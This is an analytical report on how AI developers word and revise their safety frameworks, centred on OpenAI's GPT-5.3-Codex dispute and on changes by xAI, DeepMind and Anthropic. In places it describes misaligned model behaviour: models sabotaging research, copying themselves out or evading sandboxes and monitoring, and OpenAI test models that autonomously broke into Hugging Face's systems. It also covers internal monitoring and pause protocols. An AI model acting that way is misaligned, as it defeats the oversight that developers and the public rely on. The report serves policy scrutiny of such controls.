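OpenAI's dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about when safeguards became mandatory, whereas Google and its critics disagreed about which releases a promise covered. The OpenAI dispute arose even though the company had used a firm verb, "require". OpenAI released the model in February 2026 and treated it as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors whether AI companies keep their safety promises, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the conditions for requiring the safeguards had not been met, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

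### The clause and the note on page 29

The safeguards protect against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's rules in a table. Each row covers one level of dangerous capability, with separate columns for its definition, the risk and the safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment".

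That column does not mention autonomy, but the risk column does. OpenAI wrote there that "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that could get around its sandboxes or monitoring might undermine its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack without human direction.

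In the introduction to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating the associated safeguards" for High cybersecurity. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher pointed out that readers had to reach page 29 to learn that these might not include the misalignment safeguards. In a note on that page, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that High capability alone was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI said it had meant that they are "needed when High cyber capability occurs 'in conjunction with' long-range autonomy", and that it would make this more explicit in future versions.

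| Question | The Midas Project's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards? | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability together with long-range autonomy |
| Did GPT-5.3-Codex meet the trigger? | Yes, because OpenAI treated it as High | No, because proxy tests and expert judgment did not show long-range autonomy |
| What did OpenAI owe? | Misalignment safeguards that met the High standard | Nothing under this clause |
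| Did it deliver them? | Apparently not | The question does not arise |

In the card, OpenAI came close to conceding the last point. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". A Safeguards Report is the document in which OpenAI argues that its protections are sufficient. The framework allows other ways of making that argument, and OpenAI thought the monitoring showed that the model had a low propensity for misalignment. However, its defense was that it didn't need to make the argument.

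The clause covers use inside the company, so the alleged breach was letting OpenAI's own staff use the model on a large scale without the safeguards, not releasing it to the public. The framework doesn't define "large-scale", but OpenAI described its monitoring as a large system covering all internal use of Codex through standard tools, and it did not argue that this use was small.

### Which reading fits the text

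OpenAI can point to the heading of the table's safeguards column, "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard is meant to address a risk in the column beside it. If a model can undermine OpenAI's oversight only when it is autonomous, requiring safeguards against this for a model without autonomy would be pointless.

At least one close reader found the framework unclear long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cybersecurity capability but added "probably". It said long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability" for triggering them. The post is useful evidence because nobody yet had a release to defend or attack. But it only partly helps OpenAI, since it also described the safeguards as "only clearly triggered by cyber capabilities".

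The critics thought the wording was clear. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me", and accused OpenAI of calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, investigated and also found the wording clear, according to Gallagher. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, and argued that the rule as he read it was also the better policy.

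An appendix to the framework gives them a stronger argument than the table does. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use, alone or together, to show that it has sufficiently reduced the risk from a misaligned model. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the framework describes. OpenAI would hardly need this option if the clause never applied to models without autonomy. The option makes much more sense if the clause applies to every model that is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI can satisfy it by showing that a particular model lacks autonomy. The cybersecurity row is also the only one in the table that refers to this appendix.

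Another passage supports the same reading. OpenAI lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response" for any model that has long-range autonomy and is also High in one of the framework's main categories. If OpenAI's reading is right, the cybersecurity clause largely repeats this passage. Critics read the clause as covering cybersecurity whatever the model's autonomy, so the other passage adds some protection for biology and self-improvement.

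The critics therefore have the better reading, although "unambiguous" is slightly too strong for a rule that readers have to piece together from two tables and an appendix. The practical difference is the burden of proof. On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy before using it widely, whereas OpenAI's own reading allowed it to go ahead because it had no evidence that the model was autonomous enough.

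### Testing for autonomy without a test

OpenAI's defense also depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, which the company could not establish very well. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the company's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for long-range autonomy. The one proxy it named was TerminalBench, which tests a model on tasks performed through a computer's command line.

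GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, up from 64% for its predecessor, according to figures Mowshowitz cited. A high score does not prove that a model can run a cyberattack alone, but without a threshold, OpenAI had no fixed way to tell from any score whether the model had reached the relevant level of capability. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

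Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI would be at fault even on its own reading, because a company that can't rule out a dangerous capability should treat the model as having it. OpenAI had taken this precaution for cybersecurity, treating the model as High without definitive evidence because it could not rule out the possibility. For autonomy, however, it proceeded because it did "not yet have evidence" of the capability. The framework does not explicitly require the same caution for both, so this was not clearly a breach, but OpenAI gave no good reason for the difference.

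The other evidence was mixed. OpenAI credited the model with "proficiency in autonomous operations" after its hacking tests, and testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But Irregular found that the model solved none of one set of multi-stage challenges, which supports OpenAI's judgment that it could not yet carry out a serious attack alone.

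OpenAI had plenty of warning that it would need a proper test for long-range autonomy. Until April 2025, its framework included this capability in one of its main categories. That month, OpenAI moved it to a list of capabilities needing more research and committed to investing in rigorous evaluations for everything on the list. Ten months later, it still had no rigorous evaluation for autonomy, so on OpenAI's own reading of the clause, the safeguards depended on a condition it could not reliably detect.

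### Who could settle the argument

"Require" is about as firm as "must", but it did not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about when the requirement began and OpenAI was applying it to itself. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases about which models are covered. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decisions and can act without the group. A board committee can review those decisions and the board can reverse them, but both are part of OpenAI. Gallagher noted that no independent body exists to resolve such disputes before a release.

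The firm wording still had some value. If OpenAI had written that it "may require" safeguards, the Midas Project would have had no case, and OpenAI would have had little reason to explain publicly how it understood the rule. But the wording could not stop OpenAI from interpreting the rule in its own favor on the day it released the model. If OpenAI had published the same clarification a month earlier, the Midas Project would have had a harder time accusing it of breaking the rule.

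A court might have settled the dispute, because California's SB 53 had required large developers to follow their published frameworks since January. For OpenAI, the relevant framework was most likely the Preparedness Framework, as its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with the law, did not appear until May. In February Nolan described the commitments at issue as legally binding. OpenAI reportedly replied that it was confident of complying with SB 53, without claiming that the law covered a different document.

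Some doubt remains because the Preparedness Framework was not written to fit the law. It addresses harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, whereas SB 53's threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The later document uses the law's figures. This may be why Nolan said in July that the Preparedness Framework was a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement.

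The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public since.

OpenAI has not yet published the clearer wording either. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), it wrote, "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework", but it gave no date and did not mention this clause. The April 2025 version was still current when OpenAI launched Astra in September. On 18 November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*. This document describes how the company tests alignment and monitors models used internally, but it does not amend the rule.

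### Had a model already reached Critical?

When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing in July 2026, they raised the same problem at the framework's highest level. OpenAI defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions without human help:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems.
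- It can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model in the incident looked "awfully like" it met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the model met the definition on a plain reading, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws together. But he acknowledged that the flaws might not have covered "all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer the question, according to Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers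 and would publish a technical report.

Johnston's doubt affects only the first condition. A dispute over the second would be about whether the attack strategy was new, whether Hugging Face was well enough defended, and whether the models had received only a general goal. OpenAI had not defined any of these terms precisely, so it could have argued for either answer.

The incident also weakened OpenAI's position on the February clause. The models involved were at least High in cybersecurity and had evidently acted for long periods without direction, so Johnston asked "where are the safeguards now". OpenAI could reply that testing a model is not "large-scale internal deployment", which would shift the dispute from what triggers the clause to what it covers. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of its models with tools. Its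 new system is much closer to what the critics wanted. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff who can't rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes are expected to pause the work. This monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used for the work it monitors, so complying with a strict reading of the February clause could have been expensive.

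OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer and kept its largest planned run on hold. It said it was taking the time to meet higher standards, but did not say that the framework's rule on halting development required these steps. By 7 August it had concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, yet some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter security. Whether this complied with the rule depends on whether "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the Critical level and whether the new security requirements counted as a Critical standard.

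OpenAI called Astra the first model it had designated as Critical, implying that it had not designated the July models as such. This does not establish that they fell below the Critical threshold, because OpenAI itself decides which models to designate. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Missing that aim broke no promise, but it meant that OpenAI applied its highest level under rules it had expected to replace by then.

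### A clause with one reading

OpenAI could have prevented the original dispute by adding "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy" to the clause, or "if the model also has long-range autonomy". A fuller version of the stricter rule would also deal with scope, evidence and interpretation:

> Once we treat a model as High in cybersecurity, we will not let more than 100 people in the company use it until we publish a report showing our safeguards against misalignment meet the standard in Appendix C.2. This rule applies whether or not the model has long-range autonomy. We will cite a lack of autonomy in the report only if the model scored below a limit we published before testing it. If the outside reviewer named in this framework disagrees with us about what the rule means, we will follow the reviewer's reading until we publish a new version.

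The figure of 100 is an example, and OpenAI might reasonably choose another. The rule would then clearly apply to GPT-5.3-Codex, though the appendix would still need work because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

If OpenAI preferred the narrower rule, it would need to name a test for long-range autonomy and say how the rule applies when it has no reliable test. The cautious default would be to treat the model as autonomous until a test showed otherwise, and OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity. With that default, the narrower rule would have required the same safeguards in February 2026 as the stricter one.

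## How the wording of safety frameworks has changed between versions

OpenAI could end the argument over its cybersecurity clause by publishing a clearer version, but developers can also use a new version to weaken a commitment. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven developers and found 306 changes to the substance of existing commitments. In 230 of these changes (75%), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

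That figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. If each of those counts as an improvement, the weakened share falls to about 48%. Both figures are rough, and less informative than the individual clauses, because they give a rule about paperwork the same weight as a rule about halting development. Claude models also did much of the sorting, which no person other than Zhu checked.

### From "will" and "would" to "may"

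In a draft framework published in February 2025, xAI (2025) promised to have outsiders attack the safeguards of Grok, its main model. xAI (2025) dropped that promise from the finished framework, which it published in August. In September, Google DeepMind loosened some of its wording when it replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes both versions of the DeepMind clauses below.

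| Clause | Old wording | New wording | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testers | "we will subject Grok to" tests by "internal and qualified external red teams" | No such promise | Who does the testing | None |
| xAI, law enforcement | "We would immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies" | "If we determine it is warranted, we may notify and cooperate with" them | Verb, deadline and trigger | None |
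| xAI, dangerous systems | "we would temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Verb | None |
| DeepMind, safety cases | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | Verb and trigger | None specific to this change |
| DeepMind, oversight | Three named councils, joined by "and/or" | "appropriate governance function" | Who decides | None specific to this change |
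| DeepMind, automated AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Trigger | DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its definitions |

The clause on law enforcement weakened the most between xAI's February draft and its August framework. If xAI had learned of an imminent attack and told nobody, it would have violated the February wording but not the August wording. The draft was still weaker than its verbs alone would imply, because xAI introduced the list of emergency steps with the word "potentially" and covered only future models "not currently in development". The August framework also covers models that xAI had already released.

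xAI's February draft promised to use outside testers, and the August version dropped that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* sets the promise beside an August sentence in which xAI "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted documents. But the draft already contained almost the same sentence, also with "may", so the August sentence is not the earlier promise softened from "will" to "may".

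xAI made other clauses firmer. The draft had placeholders such as "X%" where its limits should have been. In August, xAI set two actual limits for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must lie less than half the time on MASK, a published test of honesty under pressure. Zhu counted 17 weakened commitments and ten strengthened ones in this revision.

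At Google DeepMind, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the company has reduced a model's risks to an acceptable level. DeepMind would have failed to follow version 2.0 of its framework if it never updated a safety case. Under version 3.0, the company "may" update one if it decides that this is necessary. Version 3.0 also removes the names of the councils, but this matters less because version 2.0 joined them with "and/or", which already left it unclear which council would decide.

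The threshold for automated research no longer includes a number or baseline years, but Zhu's longer quotation includes an edit that may matter more. Version 2.0 covered a model that "Can or has been used" to speed up AI development, and version 3.0 covers one that "Has been used" to do so. Under a literal reading of version 3.0, a model that could double the pace of research would not reach the threshold until somebody had used it that way, which is late for a rule meant to prepare the company in advance.

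### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic has revised its policy more often than any other developer. The table tracks Anthropic's promise to stop if safeguards fell behind and some duties the company added later.

| Versions | Old wording | New wording | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 2.0 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" | Act | None for this clause |
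| 1.0 to 2.0 | Exception for an "extreme emergency" | Exception if a competitor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Exceptions | Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk |
| 2.2 to 3.0 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", in two scenarios that depend on competitors | Trigger | Pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead |
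| 3.0 to 3.1 | No equivalent | "we would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too | New statement | Clarification |
| 3.1 to 3.2 | Anthropic chooses outside reviewers "In consultation with the Board and LTBT" (the trust) | It must "obtain the approval of the LTBT" | Who decides | None, though the change log describes the new power |
| 3.3 to 3.4 | All regular-clearance staff see unredacted risk reports | "at least 200" employees see them | Scope | Some information is too sensitive to share so widely |
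| 3.3 to 3.4 | No duty to reveal redactions | "disclose the existence of each redaction" | New duty | None, but Anthropic noted that it already did this |

Anthropic made a plain promise in 2023, with a narrow exception for emergencies. GovAI quotes Anthropic's example, in which "a clearly bad actor" was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2 widened the exception to cover ordinary competitors with weaker safeguards. For example, if a rival was about to pass Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons without equivalent protections, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, though it said it would also invest significantly in urging the US government to act. GovAI concluded that this made all of Anthropic's safeguards conditional in principle. OpenAI adopted a comparable exception in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began to take competitors' risks into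 account that September.

In its change log for version 2.0, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu found no mention of the new wording about interim risk in the change log. The change was smaller than it looks in the table, because any interim measures had to give "the same level of assurance" as the missing safeguards. Anthropic narrowed its duty to pause, but it still promised to pause training if ASL-3 security was not ready and a new model matched or exceeded one that needed it.

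Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The introduction to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Anthropic now promises to delay development if it is well ahead of its competitors, or if all its relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and it cannot yet do the same. Otherwise, it has no stated duty to pause. GovAI noted that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it could not meet the commitments it retained.

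Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. The word "implied" has some basis, because Anthropic wrote in 2023 that following its safety levels "implies that we commit to pause". But by writing this, Anthropic made the commitment openly, and many readers understandably took it as binding.

In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence about strongly considering a pause, but this does not restore the old duty. Anthropic would violate it only by failing to think seriously about pausing, which outsiders could hardly prove. Anthropic says the sentence only clarifies that the company remains free to pause.

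In exchange, Anthropic took on real duties. Most importantly, it committed to regular risk reports and, two months later, gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of them. Some smaller edits weakened its commitments. In version 3.0, "Separate internal reviewers will provide comprehensive feedback" on each risk report. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", and the reviewers no longer have to be separate.

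Another edit affects which internal models a risk report must cover. Version 3.0 used Anthropic's public models as the baseline for judging an internal model's risks, whereas version 3.4 uses any model in an earlier report. Suppose one report covers a powerful internal model, and Anthropic then builds another that is only slightly riskier. The next report could omit the second model even if it were far more dangerous than anything the public can use, unless Anthropic used it for large-scale, fully autonomous research. According to Zhu, the baseline changed in version 3.1, whose edits Anthropic described as "mostly clarificatory in nature". By Zhu's count, that version weakened four commitments and added one.

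### The revisions of 2026

Six developers published major revisions in 2026 before Zhu's collection ended in September. Zhu checked five of the revisions against the developer's own account of what had changed, but the sixth developer, xAI, published no account. Zhu treated a change as clearly identified if the account would tell a reader that the change had been made and in which direction.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Changes not clearly identified |
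|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, February | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0, February | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 2, April | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| xAI, June | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver 2.0, July | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Google DeepMind and Meta strengthened more commitments than they weakened when they revised their safety frameworks. In its list of changes, DeepMind clearly identified eight of the ten commitments it strengthened but none of the six it weakened, so a reader who relied on the list would have thought the revision was better than it was.

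Meta's most conspicuous edit was to the heading for models at its "high" risk level, which it changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" and recorded in its change log. The new heading sounds more permissive, but the standard of proof is arguably higher. Meta had already told staff in the old text to reduce the risk to a moderate level, which suggests that it could have released the model afterward. Under the new text, Meta will not deploy such a model externally without "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can withstand attack.

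Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months. It now promises to do so at least every twelve months, a change it describes in its change log as adjusting the schedule "to align with regulatory obligations". This probably refers to the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which requires a review at least every twelve months. The code sets a minimum, so Microsoft could have complied without changing its schedule.

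xAI's revisions moved in different directions. In December 2025, xAI (2025) renamed its document the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and Zhu found few changes of substance. In June, xAI (2026) adopted terms from the European code, and the limit on lying disappeared. In its place, xAI promises to judge whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a margin of security". The new test covers every risk that xAI identifies, while the old one covered only dishonesty and was very lenient. But an outsider could have run MASK and shown that a model had failed, and nobody outside xAI can measure its margin of security.

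Amazon has published only one version of its framework, and OpenAI has not replaced its April 2025 version. When OpenAI last revised its framework, it dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access for model releases". The only remaining clause on the subject lets OpenAI decide when to use outside evaluators. The twelve items in the change log do not include the removal of this promise.

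### What a comparison of texts cannot show

A developer can change its wording without changing what it does. xAI dropped its promise about outside testers from its August document, but reported in the same document that independent third parties had assessed its models' hacking abilities. Outsiders were evidently still doing some testing, although testing what a model can do is different from attacking its safeguards. Anthropic strengthened its duty to reveal redactions without changing its practice.

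Readers cannot tell by comparing two versions of a framework whether a developer has learned something or retreated, and sometimes it has done both. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer. It replaced the requirement with informal estimates, saying that the science could not yet support precise ones. The correction was sensible, but it also removed a rule that Anthropic had just failed to follow.

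The timing of a change can suggest a motive but can't prove one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required a detailed safety argument once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, the ability to compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Anthropic may have raised the threshold because its models were about to reach it. It may also have concluded that the old threshold was in the wrong place, and it did start publishing risk reports that cover all its public models. Dated internal drafts would be better evidence of the reason than either version of the policy.

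### What a change log adds

When a developer publishes a change log with reasons, readers can check what it says, though this cannot prove good faith. They can compare DeepMind's statement that it had "sharpened" its thresholds with the text, and see that one threshold no longer includes a number. They can compare Microsoft's reason with the European code. xAI gave no reason for making it optional to notify the police, so readers can only guess.

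Length is a poor guide to the quality of a developer's explanation of changes. Anthropic wrote about 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and discussed the pause at length, yet Zhu found that it clearly identified only 28 of 86 changes. For example, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Developers also describe weakened commitments less clearly than strengthened ones. Across all the revisions that came with an account of the changes, Zhu found that developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments and 52% of strengthened ones. They left out 33% of weakened commitments and 30% of strengthened ones entirely, so they seem to mention both about equally often but describe the weakened ones in more general terms. Zhu drew no conclusion about motive, since the people who write these accounts may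 just be most enthusiastic about what they have added.

Anthropic publishes a redline, a copy of the policy with every edit marked, with most revisions. The redline for version 3.1 shows all five substantive changes, while the written summaries clearly identified only three. But readers cannot tell from a redline why the company made an edit or whether it weakened anything. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite and has no redline, which would have been nearly unreadable. A table matching each old commitment with its replacement and giving a reason would have been more useful to readers.

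Readers also need access to the old texts, with reliable version numbers. By late March 2025, Meta had replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones available, so two people could cite "version 1.1" and mean different rules. The log for Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists four versions, but Anthropic had taken down the first three when Zhu looked for them. In one log entry, Anthropic reports that it revised its risk tiers "across all four systemic risk categories", but outsiders can no longer check whether it raised or lowered them.

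## Arguments for and against binding language

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Critics accused it of breaking its word, but some also thought the promise had been a mistake. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic was right to abandon it but should still answer for breaking a promise. A critic can therefore condemn what Anthropic did without believing that developers should bind themselves.

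### How binding the old promise was

Anthropic's old promise to pause had an exception for competitors with weaker safeguards. In GovAI's assessment, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund gave this as one reason the loss of the promise worried them less than it worried others. Mowshowitz read the exception as an emergency measure, not as an offer to hold back only if everyone else did. He added that it covered cases where a rival was reaching the threshold anyway, whereas version 3.0 lets Anthropic get there first, even if that adds considerable risk. His reading fits the text better, although version 3.0 still requires a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead in automating AI research.

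Anthropic's staff had made the promise sound firmer than the text did. Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, told a critic of the first version that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". Habryka said that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the conditions were clear, not that they would never change. Drake Thomas, another employee, pointed out that no version defined "commitment". But he conceded that the first version and many of his colleagues had presented the promises as far more ironclad than they turned out to be, and he included himself among those who had shown poor judgment.

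Mowshowitz's main charge is that people relied on the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge academic who studies AI risk, said Anthropic had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules at a time when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed the promise had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the aim had been to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them.

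Anthropic did not breach a rule in force, because it rewrote the policy before concluding that any model required a pause. Owens would not count the policy as a full promise, since Anthropic was free to rewrite it. On Scanlon's account, however, employees who deliberately reassured worried people could have bound the company to more than the policy did. This is the strongest argument that Anthropic broke its promises, but much of the evidence for it consists of private conversations.

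### The case for binding developers

Job applicants, customers and regulators have to plan around decisions that a developer will make later, in private. Supporters of binding language argue that these groups can learn much about those decisions only from statements the developer could breach, because an aim or a "may" is consistent with almost any outcome.

Outsiders now have more access to AI developers than they did. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access like an employee's. These evaluators can observe what Anthropic does now, but not what it will do with a model it has yet to train. A more serious objection to binding language is that people can judge a company by its record without any promise. Mowshowitz himself has more hope for a company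 that takes a stand today than for one that says it will do so later.

Even when a company has a good record, a promise adds something, because the company must withdraw it publicly and face consequences for doing so. Mowshowitz described public anger as the enforcement mechanism for such promises, but this mechanism becomes less effective with use. He now reads what remains of Anthropic's policy as statements of intent, so the company's next promise will earn it less trust.

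A related argument is that pressure to release a model distorts a company's judgment, and that an earlier promise makes it harder to give in. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, worries that the earlier judgment may be the worse one, since the company knew less then. Defenders of commitments can reply that a company has difficulty telling whether new knowledge or temptation is changing its mind, so changing course should be difficult but not impossible.

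It is less clear whether promises make it harder for developers to give in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, could recall only one exception to a pattern in which companies promised expensive safety measures and reneged when it was time to pay for them. In his example, Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind because Google had agreed to an ethics board, but Google then failed to honor its side.

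More encouragingly, Karnofsky believes Anthropic's protections against jailbreaks would be weaker without the old policy, because building them required many departments with separate managers and priorities to cooperate. However, he credits the publicly declared goal more than the threat of a pause. The same threat produced little urgency when the next set of safeguards looked out of reach, and staff could only try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope for the best. A promise probably changes behavior most when the people bound by it can see how to keep it.

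Firm terms might also help companies and governments coordinate, if developers would slow down once confident that others would too. Karnofsky rejects that premise because he thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Anthropic can point to some success, since other developers soon published similar frameworks and governments later drew on them. But rivals could copy the format without becoming more confident in each other's plans, especially as OpenAI added its own exception for competitors.

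Binding language may help regulators more than it helps rival companies. Karnofsky observed that governments find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz used this observation to argue against him. If laws follow existing commitments, he argued, a company that abandons its commitments leaves lawmakers with less to copy. Karnofsky answers that companies were never going to pause alone, and that lawmakers are better off knowing this.

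Finally, firm wording makes a retreat easier to detect. Journalists could report that Anthropic had dropped its central pledge because the pledge was definite. Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed tripwires, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. Many frameworks have been edited without announcement, so a retreat from firm wording may still go unnoticed, but people who compare versions can find it. A stronger objection from critics of fixed rules is that a company bound by a strict rule may leave the rule unchanged and skew its assessment of the model.

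### The case against

A developer that must stop once a model crosses a threshold has a strong reason to decide that the model has not crossed it. Karnofsky said he had felt enormous pressure at Anthropic to reach such conclusions, though he did not think the company's conclusions had been unreasonable. This incentive affects the decision only if crossing the threshold would hurt the developer and the evidence is ambiguous enough to support either conclusion.

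Crossing a threshold does not always place a heavy burden on a developer. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections without proof that its models needed them. It was able to implement those protections, but Karnofsky thought the next level might have required a pause of years. When the evidence is inconclusive, developers could let outsiders decide. Anthropic says that no well-established organizations do this work. Williams and Freund replied that Anthropic could encourage such organizations by committing to work with them.

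Version 3.0 reduces Anthropic's incentive to put off concluding that a model is "highly capable", but does not remove it. Under the current policy, reaching that conclusion may still commit Anthropic to an outside review or a delay.

The scientific argument against binding language is that nobody can reliably test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a rule written now will probably require the wrong thing later. Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests do not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Karnofsky suspects that the old rules led Anthropic to put too much effort into guarding model weights and too little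 into routine security.

Poor tests do not by themselves justify soft wording. A developer could promise to assume the worst until a test shows otherwise, and review its list of safeguards every year. Mowshowitz mocked the idea that a company unable to evaluate a model has no choice but to release it. But if tests can almost never rule out danger, assuming the worst means stopping for a long time. The argument then shifts from science to whether a company should stop while others continue.

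Anthropic's main argument against stopping alone depends on four claims:

- If Anthropic paused, its competitors would carry on.
- Those competitors would be less careful.
- Anthropic does more good by staying at the frontier than harm by pushing it forward.
- A pause would not persuade governments or rivals to act.

Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) accepted that competitors might carry on and proposed a trial in which a company would stop training, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This limits the competitive disadvantage but doesn't remove it. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

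Every developer can make the claim about careless competitors, which weakens it. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compared two plans. One was an entrepreneur's openly nationalistic call to race ahead. The other, defended by the blogger Scott Alexander, was for careful companies to build powerful AI as early as possible and use their lead to make it safe. Buterin thought the two plans were basically the same in practice.

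Amodei insists that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means setting an example, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then take much more interest in the practice. But he also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company that is behind can still set an example to some extent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, drew the natural conclusion that Anthropic could lead on safety from second place. Amodei thinks it would have less influence, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much influence it would lose or how much time the world would gain.

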